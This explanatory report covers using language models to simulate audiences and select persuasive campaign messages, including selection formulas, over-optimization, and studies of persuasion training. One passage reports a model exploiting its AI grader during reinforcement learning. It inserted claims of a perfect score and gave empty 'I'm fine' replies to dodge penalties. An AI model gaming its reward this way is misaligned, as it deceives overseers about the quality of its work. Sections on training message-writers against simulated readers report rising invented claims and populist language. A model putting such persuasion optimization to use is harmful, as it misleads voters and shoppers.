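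| Model | Average error in effect size | Correlation with real effects | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 0.224 | 0.87 | 38 of 42 |
| The same model before this training | 0.798 | 0.67 | 34 of 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.254 | 0.68 | 34 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.957 | 0.70 | 35 of 42 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.895 | 0.54 | 33 of 42 |

The errors in the second column are in standard deviations, and those of the general models are very large. An error of nearly 4 is far bigger than almost any real effect in psychology. Much of the error probably comes from variance compression, which reporting effects in points would largely correct without any training. In one study, all three general models produced a pair of conditions with no variation.

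The other two columns allow a fairer comparison. Chiron's correlation is clearly higher, though it is based on 25 effects from eight studies. Chiron's agreement on direction was 90.5%, which is three more correct answers than Claude Opus 5.5 gave.

Chiron also finds significant effects less often than the other models. It correctly found no significant effect in 14 cases, compared with 2 to 5 for the others, but it detected only 20 of the effects that were significant in people, while the others detected 29 to 31. A campaign that mainly wants to avoid paying for useless messages might accept missing more real effects.

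Ye and colleagues never split a study's conditions between the training and test sets, but the studies' labels suggest that 8 of the 15 test studies come from the same articles as training studies (one pair is labeled 6a and 6b). If so, Chiron had already learned from closely related experiments, and its scores overstate how well it would do on unrelated ones.

Chiron's predictions about individuals also suggest that its training helps less on new material. In 25 areas that the training covered, Chiron correctly predicted 52.2% of people's withheld answers, compared with 42.5% for GPT-6 Sol. In four areas left out of that part of the training, Chiron predicted 39.1% and GPT-6 Sol 37.0%.

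The experiments were scenarios from management and psychology journals, and Ye and colleagues report no test on persuasive messages.

### What chatbot training does to a simulator

Developers usually make a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions, reason and be helpful. The further training makes the model easier to use, but Binz and colleagues found that it also makes the model fit human behavior less closely.

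Researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with later versions of the same models on Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's dataset with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured fit by the probability each model assigned to people's real responses. On average, fit was worse by 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions, by 0.14 after training to reason, and by 0.07 after training to process images. The base model fit better in almost every direct comparison.

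These differences are small (researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect), but they have been growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the loss was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. Base models kept improving over the generations that Binz and colleagues could compare, so the growing gap means that newer chatbots fall further short of their own base models, not that they are worse simulators than older chatbots.

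Binz and colleagues found that a model's top answer was right less often after chatbot training. Overly consistent answers therefore can't fully explain the loss, because a model that only became more confident in the same answer would be right just as often as before. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly removes some of the biases that people have. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives the average loss by type of task, from 0.06 in economic games to 0.12 in reasoning and 0.18 in experiments on language. Persuasion is not among the types it lists.

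Telling the models about each participant barely helped. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire scores to the prompt, and the fit changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This held even in experiments on child development, where age matters, and it agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for demographic personas.

This evidence alone does not justify switching to a base model for message testing. A base model continues text and may not carry out a task as asked, and companies that sell access to chatbots seldom offer the base version. Some evidence also favors models trained to follow instructions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) credits that training with helping models reproduce the results of nine laboratory experiments in operations management. But its criterion was whether the simulated result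 was statistically significant, and Chiron's results show that a model can do well on that by exaggerating effects. A model could therefore get better at finding the direction of an effect while getting worse at matching the spread of people's answers.

The starting point also seems to matter less once a model has had enough training on human behavior. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on 62 public datasets containing 21.4 million interactions, from Reddit threads to psychology experiments. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on 23 tasks such as playing a character or predicting a person's reply. Before this training, the chatbot version of a model with 8 billion parameters scored far higher than the base version (an average of 48.3 out of 100, against 26.9), probably because many of the tasks require a model to follow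 instructions. After both stages of training, the chatbot version scored 65.7 and the base version 64.6.

The trained model's average was close to those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored between 64.8 and 65.5. That is remarkable for such a small model, but its advantage was in conversation. On questions from SocSci210, the part of the benchmark closest to message testing, it scored 75.1, while the three general models scored 77.2 to 78.0 and the small chatbot without the new training scored 73.6. Each score comes from 100 questions, so these gaps could be partly chance. Still, the results give no reason to expect that general training on human behavior lets a small model beat a large one at predicting responses in experiments.

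Human-sounding text is also weak evidence that a model simulates people well. The version trained only on the 62 datasets scored 13.4 on a measure of how human a text seems, higher than the finished model's 11.9, but averaged only 41.1 on the 23 tasks.

During reinforcement learning, the model also learned to exploit the grading. Another language model graded many of the tasks. In one task, the trained model began inserting remarks into the dialogue about the perfect score its relationship deserved, and it did this in roughly 20% to 25% of cases until Zhou and colleagues added a penalty. In another, the grader subtracted points for each mistake, and the model learned to give replies like "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to mark wrong.

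OdysSim's training data include persuasion dialogues, but Zhou and colleagues don't present any of the 23 tasks as a test of a message's effect. The models trained on headline clicks are therefore still better evidence that training can help someone choose between messages, even though a click isn't persuasion (reward models trained to predict persuasion are a more direct approach). A campaign with many randomized tests of its own would probably gain more from training a model on their results than from adopting any of the general models.

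## How much can be gained by searching with an imperfect simulator?

A language model can write thousands of versions of a leaflet, and a simulator can score them all before anyone prints one. The simplest way to use the scores is to keep the highest-scoring of N candidate messages, which is called best-of-N selection. Even with a weak simulator, this can produce some gain, and it can work better than a human test that covers only a few messages. But the gain grows slowly with N, the winning message's real effect is far smaller than predicted, and searching too hard can make the result worse.

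### The gain from keeping the best of N

Suppose the true effects of the candidates have a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the simulator's scores have a correlation of $r$ with them. If scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a message whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true effect $r \times s \times z$ points above average. The highest of N scores is, on average, $m(N)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So the chosen message beats the average candidate by

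$$\text{gain} = r \times s \times m(N)$$

With $s = 1$ point, the gains are:

| Candidates | $m(N)$ | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.8 | Gain if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 3.85 |

Using a simulator with a correlation of $r$ = 0.4 to pick the best of 10,000 candidates gains 1.54 points, the same as picking the best of 10 with perfect knowledge. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain by only about half, and doubling the gain from 100 candidates would take about 2 million. Doubling $r$ doubles the gain for any number of candidates, so improving a simulator usually raises the gain more than running it on more candidates.

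A correlation of 0.4 is plausible, since GPT-4's predictions had correlations of 0.47 with the results of survey megastudies and 0.27 with those of field megastudies. Under the same normal assumption, a simulator with correlation $r$ puts a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$ of random pairs in the right order, which is 63% when $r$ is 0.4.

### What the simulator is worth in human respondents

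A human test is also an imperfect scorer, because each measured effect contains sampling noise. If people's answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $n$ people see each message, the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the measured effects have a correlation of $s/\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}$ with the true ones. Setting this equal to $r$ gives the number of people per message that would match the simulator:

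$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} \times \frac{r^2}{1 - r^2}$$

With $\sigma = 25$ points, $s = 1$ and $r = 0.4$, this is 625 × 0.16/0.84, or about 119 people per message. The simulator provides the equivalent of this small sample for every message, so a campaign would need about 1.2 million respondents to match it on 10,000 messages.

A campaign with 10,000 respondents could instead test 10 drafts on 1,000 people each. The results would correlate at 0.78 with the true effects, and picking the top-scoring draft would give an expected gain of 1.21 points. Using the simulator to choose among 1,000 drafts gives a slightly larger expected gain (1.30 points), although the simulator is much less accurate about each draft.

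### What the formula assumes

The candidates have to be independent draws from the same pool. Ten thousand drafts from one prompt may be close paraphrases of one another, which would make $s$ small and the effective number of candidates much lower than 10,000.

The value of $r$ has to come from messages with the same aim. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 was calculated across unrelated experiments, so it is too high to use as $r$ when choosing between bus leaflets.

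The campaign also has to correct $r$ for noise in the human results. If 500 people see each message, with $\sigma = 25$ and $s = 1$, the reliability of the measured effects is 1/(1 + 1.25) = 0.44. An observed correlation of 0.27 then becomes 0.27/√0.44, or about 0.4, so without the correction the campaign would underestimate $r$ by a third.

Finally, the formula assumes that scores are as informative about the highest-scoring candidates as about the rest. This is often false, and the failure gets worse as N grows.

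### How much real messages vary

The best evidence on $s$ comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people each watched one of 617 video adverts or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had access to every experiment that met their criteria, including those that found no effect.

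The measured effects vary more than the true ones because of sampling noise, so Hewitt and colleagues used a meta-analysis to separate the two. The table gives the spread of true effects among adverts in the same experiment, which is what matters to a campaign choosing between them. The last column applies the selection formula:

| Adverts | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects (95% interval) | Gain from the best of 100 if r = 0.4 |
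|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 races | 2.27 points | 1.26 (0.75 to 1.82) | 1.26 points |
| 2020 races below president | 1.18 points | 0.37 (0 to 0.78) | 0.37 points |
| 2020 presidential race | 0.85 points | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.48) | 0.33 points |

These gains are small in absolute terms but would make the chosen advert 31% to 56% more effective than the average one.

The last column probably overstates the gain for 2020, because it keeps $r$ at 0.4 while $s$ shrinks. With $s = 1$, a correlation of 0.4 implies that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the errors stay that size while $s$ falls to 0.33 points, the correlation drops to 0.14 and the gain from 100 candidates drops to 0.12 points. When the errors are much larger than the differences between messages, halving those differences cuts the gain to about a quarter of its size.

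Results from past elections also do little to predict which adverts will do well. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code adverts for features such as tone, messenger and the use of facts. In 38 of 39 checks, the direction or the statistical significance of a feature's effect changed between elections. A simulator that has learned what worked in 2018 could therefore have a much lower $r$ in 2020.

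All these effects come from surveys that people answered immediately after watching. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms the researchers' estimate that survey effects are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. If every advert's effect shrinks by the same factor, the ranking stays the same and choosing well is still valuable. In simulations that assume this and that untested advertising costs $200 per vote, a campaign with $5 million gains about 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more if it tests its adverts on people.

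Nobody has properly tested the assumption of equal shrinkage, and some adverts' effects may fade faster than others'. If survey effects had a correlation of 0.7 with effects on real votes, and the simulator predicted real effects only through its 0.4 correlation with survey effects, its correlation with real effects would be 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The same simulations use costs of $2.50 per respondent and $15,000 per advert produced. At those prices, testing a finished video on 119 respondents costs about $300, so a simulator saves very little per video. It is much more useful for text and scripts, which cost almost nothing to draft.

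### Choosing a different message for each group

A campaign could also search for the best message for each group of voters. The extra gain depends on how much a message's effect varies between groups. Suppose messages' overall effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the differences between a group's effects and the overall effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Effects within a group then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12 points. A campaign that knew the exact effects of 10 messages would gain 1.72 points by choosing the best one for each group, compared with 1.54 by choosing one for everyone. A campaign using a simulator gets this extra gain only if the simulator can predict how groups differ, which simulators have so far done poorly.

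Splitting the audience more finely may not make messages more persuasive. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) studied how much campaigns gain by matching messages to people in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to MIT News, targeting on one attribute gave as much persuasive advantage as targeting on more. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports a similar result for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

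### Why the winner disappoints

Even if a simulator's scores are right on average for ordinary messages, the highest score found in a search will usually be much too high. The message with that score got it partly because it is good and partly because the simulator overrates it.

If scores equal true effects plus unrelated normal errors with standard deviation $e$, then

$$\text{expected true advantage} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{predicted advantage}$$

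where the advantage is measured from the average candidate. The fraction equals $r^2$, which is 0.16 in the example. The scores there have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best of 10,000 has a predicted advantage of 2.5 × 3.85, or 9.6 points. Its expected true advantage is 1.54. The usual effect-size inflation would make the prediction even less realistic.

Human tests also overstate the winner's advantage, but to a lesser degree. If 500 people see each of 10 messages, the winner's measured advantage averages about 2.3 points, while its real advantage averages about 1.0. A campaign that needs to know the size of the effect should test the winner again on new people.

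### When more search makes the result worse

So far the true gain has always risen with N, however slowly. In practice it can stop rising or fall. This is called over-optimization, and it happens because the simulator's errors are not just random noise.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains an invented statistic. On average, the simulator scores these drafts 10 points above the mean, but they are really 2 points below it because readers distrust them. Among 10 drafts, the chance of there being one is about 1%, so the flaw hardly matters. Among 10,000 there will be about ten, and one of them will almost certainly get the highest score. The chosen leaflet will then be more than a point worse than the average draft, although the formula predicted a gain of 1.54. The correlation may still be close to 0.4 across ordinary drafts, but near the top of the ranking the scores no longer identify the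 better messages.

Checking a simulator on ordinary messages can easily miss this flaw, because a sample of 200 drafts would probably not contain an example of it. Search also tends to produce messages unlike those the simulator learned from, especially when a program keeps rewriting the highest-scoring draft.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect. The researchers studied reward models, which are trained to give a score, in this case for how good a chatbot's reply is. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then picked replies by the smaller models' scores and checked how the large model scored those replies.

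As N grew, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the researchers fitted the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in the large model's score, and $d$ measures how far selection moves the replies from what the chatbot would normally write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the improvement is 0.90 for 10 candidates, 1.18 for 100, 1.25 for 1,000 and 1.22 for 10,000.

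This curve is closely related to the selection formula. For N between 10 and 10,000, $m(N)$ is about 1.3 times $d$, so the term $\alpha d$ behaves almost exactly like $r \times s \times m(N)$. The term $\beta d^2$ is the loss that the selection formula leaves out. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed its predictions for searches of up to 60,000.

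More training data helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the researchers worked out how much search a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a search of strength $K$ (the square of $d$), the achievable gain grows roughly as

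$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

The amount of data or the amount of search, whichever is smaller, limits the gain. Since $K$ is close to $\ln N - 1$, the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Searching more candidates than that brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, and with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. They note that the whole process behaves like picking from normal draws with noisy information, which supports using the simple formula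 as a first approximation.

Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, reports it in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not solve the problem.

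These experiments all used another model in place of people, and the replies were not attempts to persuade anyone. The results show that the true score can fall while the predicted score rises, but a campaign can't use them to work out at what N this will happen with its leaflets. To find out, the campaign has to test some of the highest-scoring drafts on people.

### Testing a shortlist on people

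The simplest way to add human data is to let the simulator discard most of the drafts and have people judge the rest. With $s = 1$, $r = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 25$ again, the expected gains under the normal assumptions are:

| Plan | Human respondents | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| People test 10 random drafts | 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| The simulator picks the best of 1,000 drafts | 0 | 1.3 points |
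| The simulator shortlists 10 of 1,000, and people test those | 10,000 | 2.1 points |

The combination works well because the shortlisted drafts are already about 1.1 points better than average, and people can improve on that by choosing among them. The true effects of these drafts still have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

A shortlist also limits the damage from over-optimization if some sound drafts reach it. In the example with invented statistics, most of the ten highest-scoring drafts out of 10,000 would share the flaw, so it makes sense to include a few lower-ranked drafts and the best message already in use.

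Hullman and colleagues support using simulators for this kind of screening but warn that the ranking is less informative than it looks. They cite a project by Manning and colleagues in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones. Competing messages usually differ only slightly in effect, so the order within a shortlist may mean very little. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish the simulated rankings they used alongside the human results, which would show how coarse such rankings are.

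### Prediction-powered estimation

Screening uses the simulator before the human test, while prediction-powered estimation, which Li and Ji recommend, uses it afterwards to make the human results more precise.

Simply adding simulated answers to the human ones would be risky even if the simulator were very accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researcher is studying, such as which message a person saw.

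The version that Hullman and colleagues give adds a weight, $\lambda$, to the earlier formula:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_n - \lambda\left(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\right)$$

As before, $\bar y_n$ is the average human answer, $\bar f_n$ is the simulator's average for the same people, and $\bar f_N$ is its average for a much larger simulated sample. The estimate does not use the simulator's predictions when $\lambda$ is 0, and it is the same as the earlier formula when $\lambda$ is 1.

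Say 200 people read leaflet A and their support averages 46. The simulator predicts 57 for those 200 people and 55 for 10,000 profiles that represent the city's voters. Its predictions are about 10 points too high, but the gap between 57 and 55 suggests that the participants are a little more favorable than voters in general. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 46 − 0.5 × (57 − 55) = 45.

When the simulated sample is very large, the best $\lambda$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the real answers and divided by that of the simulated ones. If the correlation is 0.3 and the standard deviations are 25 for real answers and 15 for simulated ones, the best $\lambda$ is 0.5. The variance of the estimate then falls by 0.3², or 9%, so 200 people plus the simulation give about as precise an estimate as 220 people alone.

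The gains in practice have been about this size. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Broska and colleagues, who added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. In another project with 100 human answers from two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

The method needs human participants from the same population as the simulated sample, and a simulator that was not trained on their answers. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka develop versions for randomized experiments that give unbiased estimates of the average treatment effect even in small samples. They also provide software to help researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

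Prediction-powered estimation doesn't use the simulator's predictions about which message is better, which limits its value for choosing between messages. If the simulator overrated leaflet A by 20 points, $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ would both rise by 20 and the estimate would stay at 45. This cancellation makes the method safe, but it also means that the simulator helps only by predicting which people are more favorable. A simulator that ranks messages well but can't tell individuals apart would add almost nothing.

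A campaign can also use the simulator's ranking by averaging each message's human result with its simulator score, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. In the running example, the simulator's score is worth 119 extra respondents per message. Averaging raises the correlation with true effects from 0.27 to 0.46 if 50 people saw each message, but only from 0.67 to 0.71 if 500 did. However, any bias in the simulator's scores carries over into the average.

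### Calibrating on past experiments

A company that has already tested many messages can use those results to correct a simulator before the next test. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), by three researchers at Spotify, explains when this works. The company uses past experiments with both human and simulated outcomes to fit a function that predicts the human outcome from the simulated one and background characteristics. It then simulates the new experiment and applies the function to the outputs.

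This gives the right average effect under two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, once the simulated outcome and the background characteristics are known, knowing which message was shown does not improve the prediction of the human outcome. It fails if leaflets A and B get the same simulated score but B has a photograph that moves readers and that the simulator cannot process, because readers will respond more strongly to B than its score implies. Comparability means that simulated and human outcomes are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old ones. It would fail if, for instance, readers had grown tired of a style that used to work.

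Neither condition requires simulated people to answer exactly as real people do. A simulator that is always 10 points too high, or that doubles every effect, can still satisfy them.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on Upworthy headlines. They selected 417 randomized tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not, and had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times.

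| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 percentage points | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Corrected with a linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
| Corrected with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The uncorrected model got the direction right but underestimated the effect, whereas the usual error is to overestimate it. Persson and colleagues conclude that the two more flexible corrections, boosted trees and the random forest, close the gap. That reading is generous, because both still miss about a third of the effect, and 417 tests are too few to distinguish gaps of that size from chance.

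Averaging several predictions for each headline brought the estimates closer to the human result, and most of the improvement came from the first few predictions. A single prediction sampled from a model is a noisy measurement, and the noise makes any function fitted to such predictions too flat. If the random part of a single prediction has the same variance as the useful part, a linear correction recovers half of the effect from one prediction and 10/11 of it from the average of ten.

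Surrogacy is partly testable. If it holds, the corrected predictions should match the average human outcome for each version in past experiments. The linear correction failed this test on later Upworthy data, and the flexible corrections passed. But passing the test on old messages can't establish that surrogacy holds for a new one. Persson and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error that arises when new data differ from old. For the Upworthy data the limit was 3.3, which is useless because click rates lie between 0 and 1. The actual error was tiny.

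Calibration also improves the ranking of messages less than it improves estimates of effect sizes. Rescaling the scores leaves the messages in the same order, so a correction can change the ranking only if it uses other information, such as headline length.

Search makes the conditions harder to meet because it favors unusual messages, which are rare in past experiments. Persson and colleagues make a similar point about new interventions in general and recommend a small human pilot when the risk justifies it. The pilot should be larger when the message is unlike earlier ones or when a wrong choice would be expensive compared with testing another person.

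### Letting the test adapt

An ordinary A/B test shows every version to the same number of people, even versions that are doing clearly worse. An adaptive test shows the better versions to more people as results arrive. In a test of headlines, one common rule, called upper confidence bound, scores each headline by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its click rate so far, and shows the next visitor the headline with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as a headline collects more views, so a promising headline with few views still gets shown.

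Such a test starts with no data, so it has to show bad headlines to learn that they are bad. *LOLA* (2024) describes a system that starts with a language model's predicted click rates instead. On the Upworthy data, it did better than the predictions alone, an adaptive test without predictions, and an ordinary test followed by a fixed choice. When there were few visitors, the predictions alone also beat both tests, because there was too little time to learn from clicks. With more visitors, the system could rely increasingly on the real results.

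Clicks suit this method because they arrive within seconds. A campaign that wants votes would have to use survey answers to guide the test instead, and the message that does best in surveys may not be the one that wins the most votes.

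## What happens when messages are optimized against a predicted audience?

Best-of-N selection leaves the model that writes the messages unchanged. A developer can also train that model on the audience's predicted reactions, so that its drafts score higher before any selection. Researchers have tried both methods, using either simulated audiences or scorers trained on real people's responses. The messages usually became more persuasive, though often by only a few points, and tended to contain more invented or inaccurate claims. There were exceptions, which help explain what went wrong.

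### Training against 20 simulated readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

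GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas. Each persona read two messages based on the same source, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message. The personas were not a sample of anyone's customers or voters. El and Zou print two of them as examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, the model writes two messages. It is then trained on the one that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the other message is discarded. The loss is the same logarithmic penalty that most fine-tuned simulators are trained with, applied to the preferred text.

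The other method, text feedback, adds a second penalty for failing to predict what all 20 personas wrote about the two messages. A vote only shows which message won, while a comment can show, for example, that the battery life was convincing and the opening joke wasn't. Neither method's loss includes a term for accuracy.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version for the audience's votes. The table gives the trained model's win rate in points above 50%:

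| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

El and Zou describe their largest sales result as a 6.3% increase. This means that the trained model won 56.3% of head-to-head choices, which doesn't measure how many more people would buy anything.

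### How much misconduct rose

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of misconduct. These are the shares of messages it flagged:

| Behavior | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
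| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation after rejection fine-tuning amounts to about five more pitches.

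Some of the headline comparisons also combine results from different runs. El and Zou pair a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the rise in deception came from training with text feedback. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

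"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a number in the message that was not in the source. One flagged post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from 78 to 80. The check would miss an invented endorsement, and it would flag a correct figure that was not in the source. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which need not be false. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 messages, but 20 messages per check is a small test for behavior this rare.

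Llama's posts are the clear exception. They won more votes after training, but the share containing invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53% when the training used text feedback.

El and Zou found more exceptions when they repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose personas specified only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The average gains with text feedback were larger than before (7.4 points in sales, 6.0 in elections and 5.8 on social media), but misconduct rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, against 18 of 20 with the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism still rose every time. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts mostly fell. So higher scores don't always come with more misconduct, and the results depend considerably on the choice of simulated audience.

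### One test on people

El and Zou tested one of these results on people, using Llama's sales pitches after training with text feedback. For each of 49 products, 19 participants read one pitch from the trained model and one from the untrained model, then chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), compared with 55.9% of the time for the simulated audience.

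This is good evidence that some of the gain carries over to people, which is surprising given who the personas were. The model can't have learned much about American shoppers from personas like Dorothy, so it had probably learned to write pitches that appeal to almost anyone.

The close match between 56.2% and 55.9% is weaker evidence, because chance could easily have moved the human figure by several points. The standard error would be 1.6 points if all 925 choices were independent, but they were not, because 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If the true preference varied between products with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be about 2.6 points and the 95% interval would run from 51% to 61%.

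The participants also didn't buy anything, and they saw only the two pitches, with no product description to check them against. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the source did not mention the material. A shopper might like that pitch and then return the case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which their simulated audience had little means of doing.

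The researchers did not test the speeches or posts on people, although disinformation rose most in Qwen's posts. The sales test also doesn't show that people reward false claims. GPT-4o flagged such claims in 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so a set of 49 would contain about one flagged pitch. People must have preferred the trained model's pitches mainly for other reasons.

### A scorer trained on real conversations

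Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained their scorer on people's responses instead, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model trying to persuade them. These participants rated their agreement with a position on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

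To make the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's belief would change. In new conversations, which lasted about seven turns, they generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection).

| Persuading models | Candidates per turn | Extra persuasion from the reward model |
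|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters | 12 | +2.32 points |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 12 | −0.08 points |
| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 20 | +0.80 points |

The first and last gains are statistically clear, but the middle figure is indistinguishable from zero. Across all the commercial models, the gain was 0.63 points. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest computer and a good reward model could therefore get close to the persuasiveness of a large commercial model of that time.

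Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were more alike. The selection formula, gain = $r \times s \times m(N)$, allows a rough comparison. If each conversation involved a single choice, $r \times s$ would be about 1.4 points for the gain of 2.32 points from 12 candidates, and about 0.4 points for the gain of 0.80 points from 20. The lower value would mean that the candidates varied less in quality or that the scorer ranked them less accurately. The researchers selected only among replies to the same prompt, so choosing among replies written with different strategies might have produced a larger gain.

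Adding information about the person did little. Across all the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, personalization was worth 0.43 points on average.

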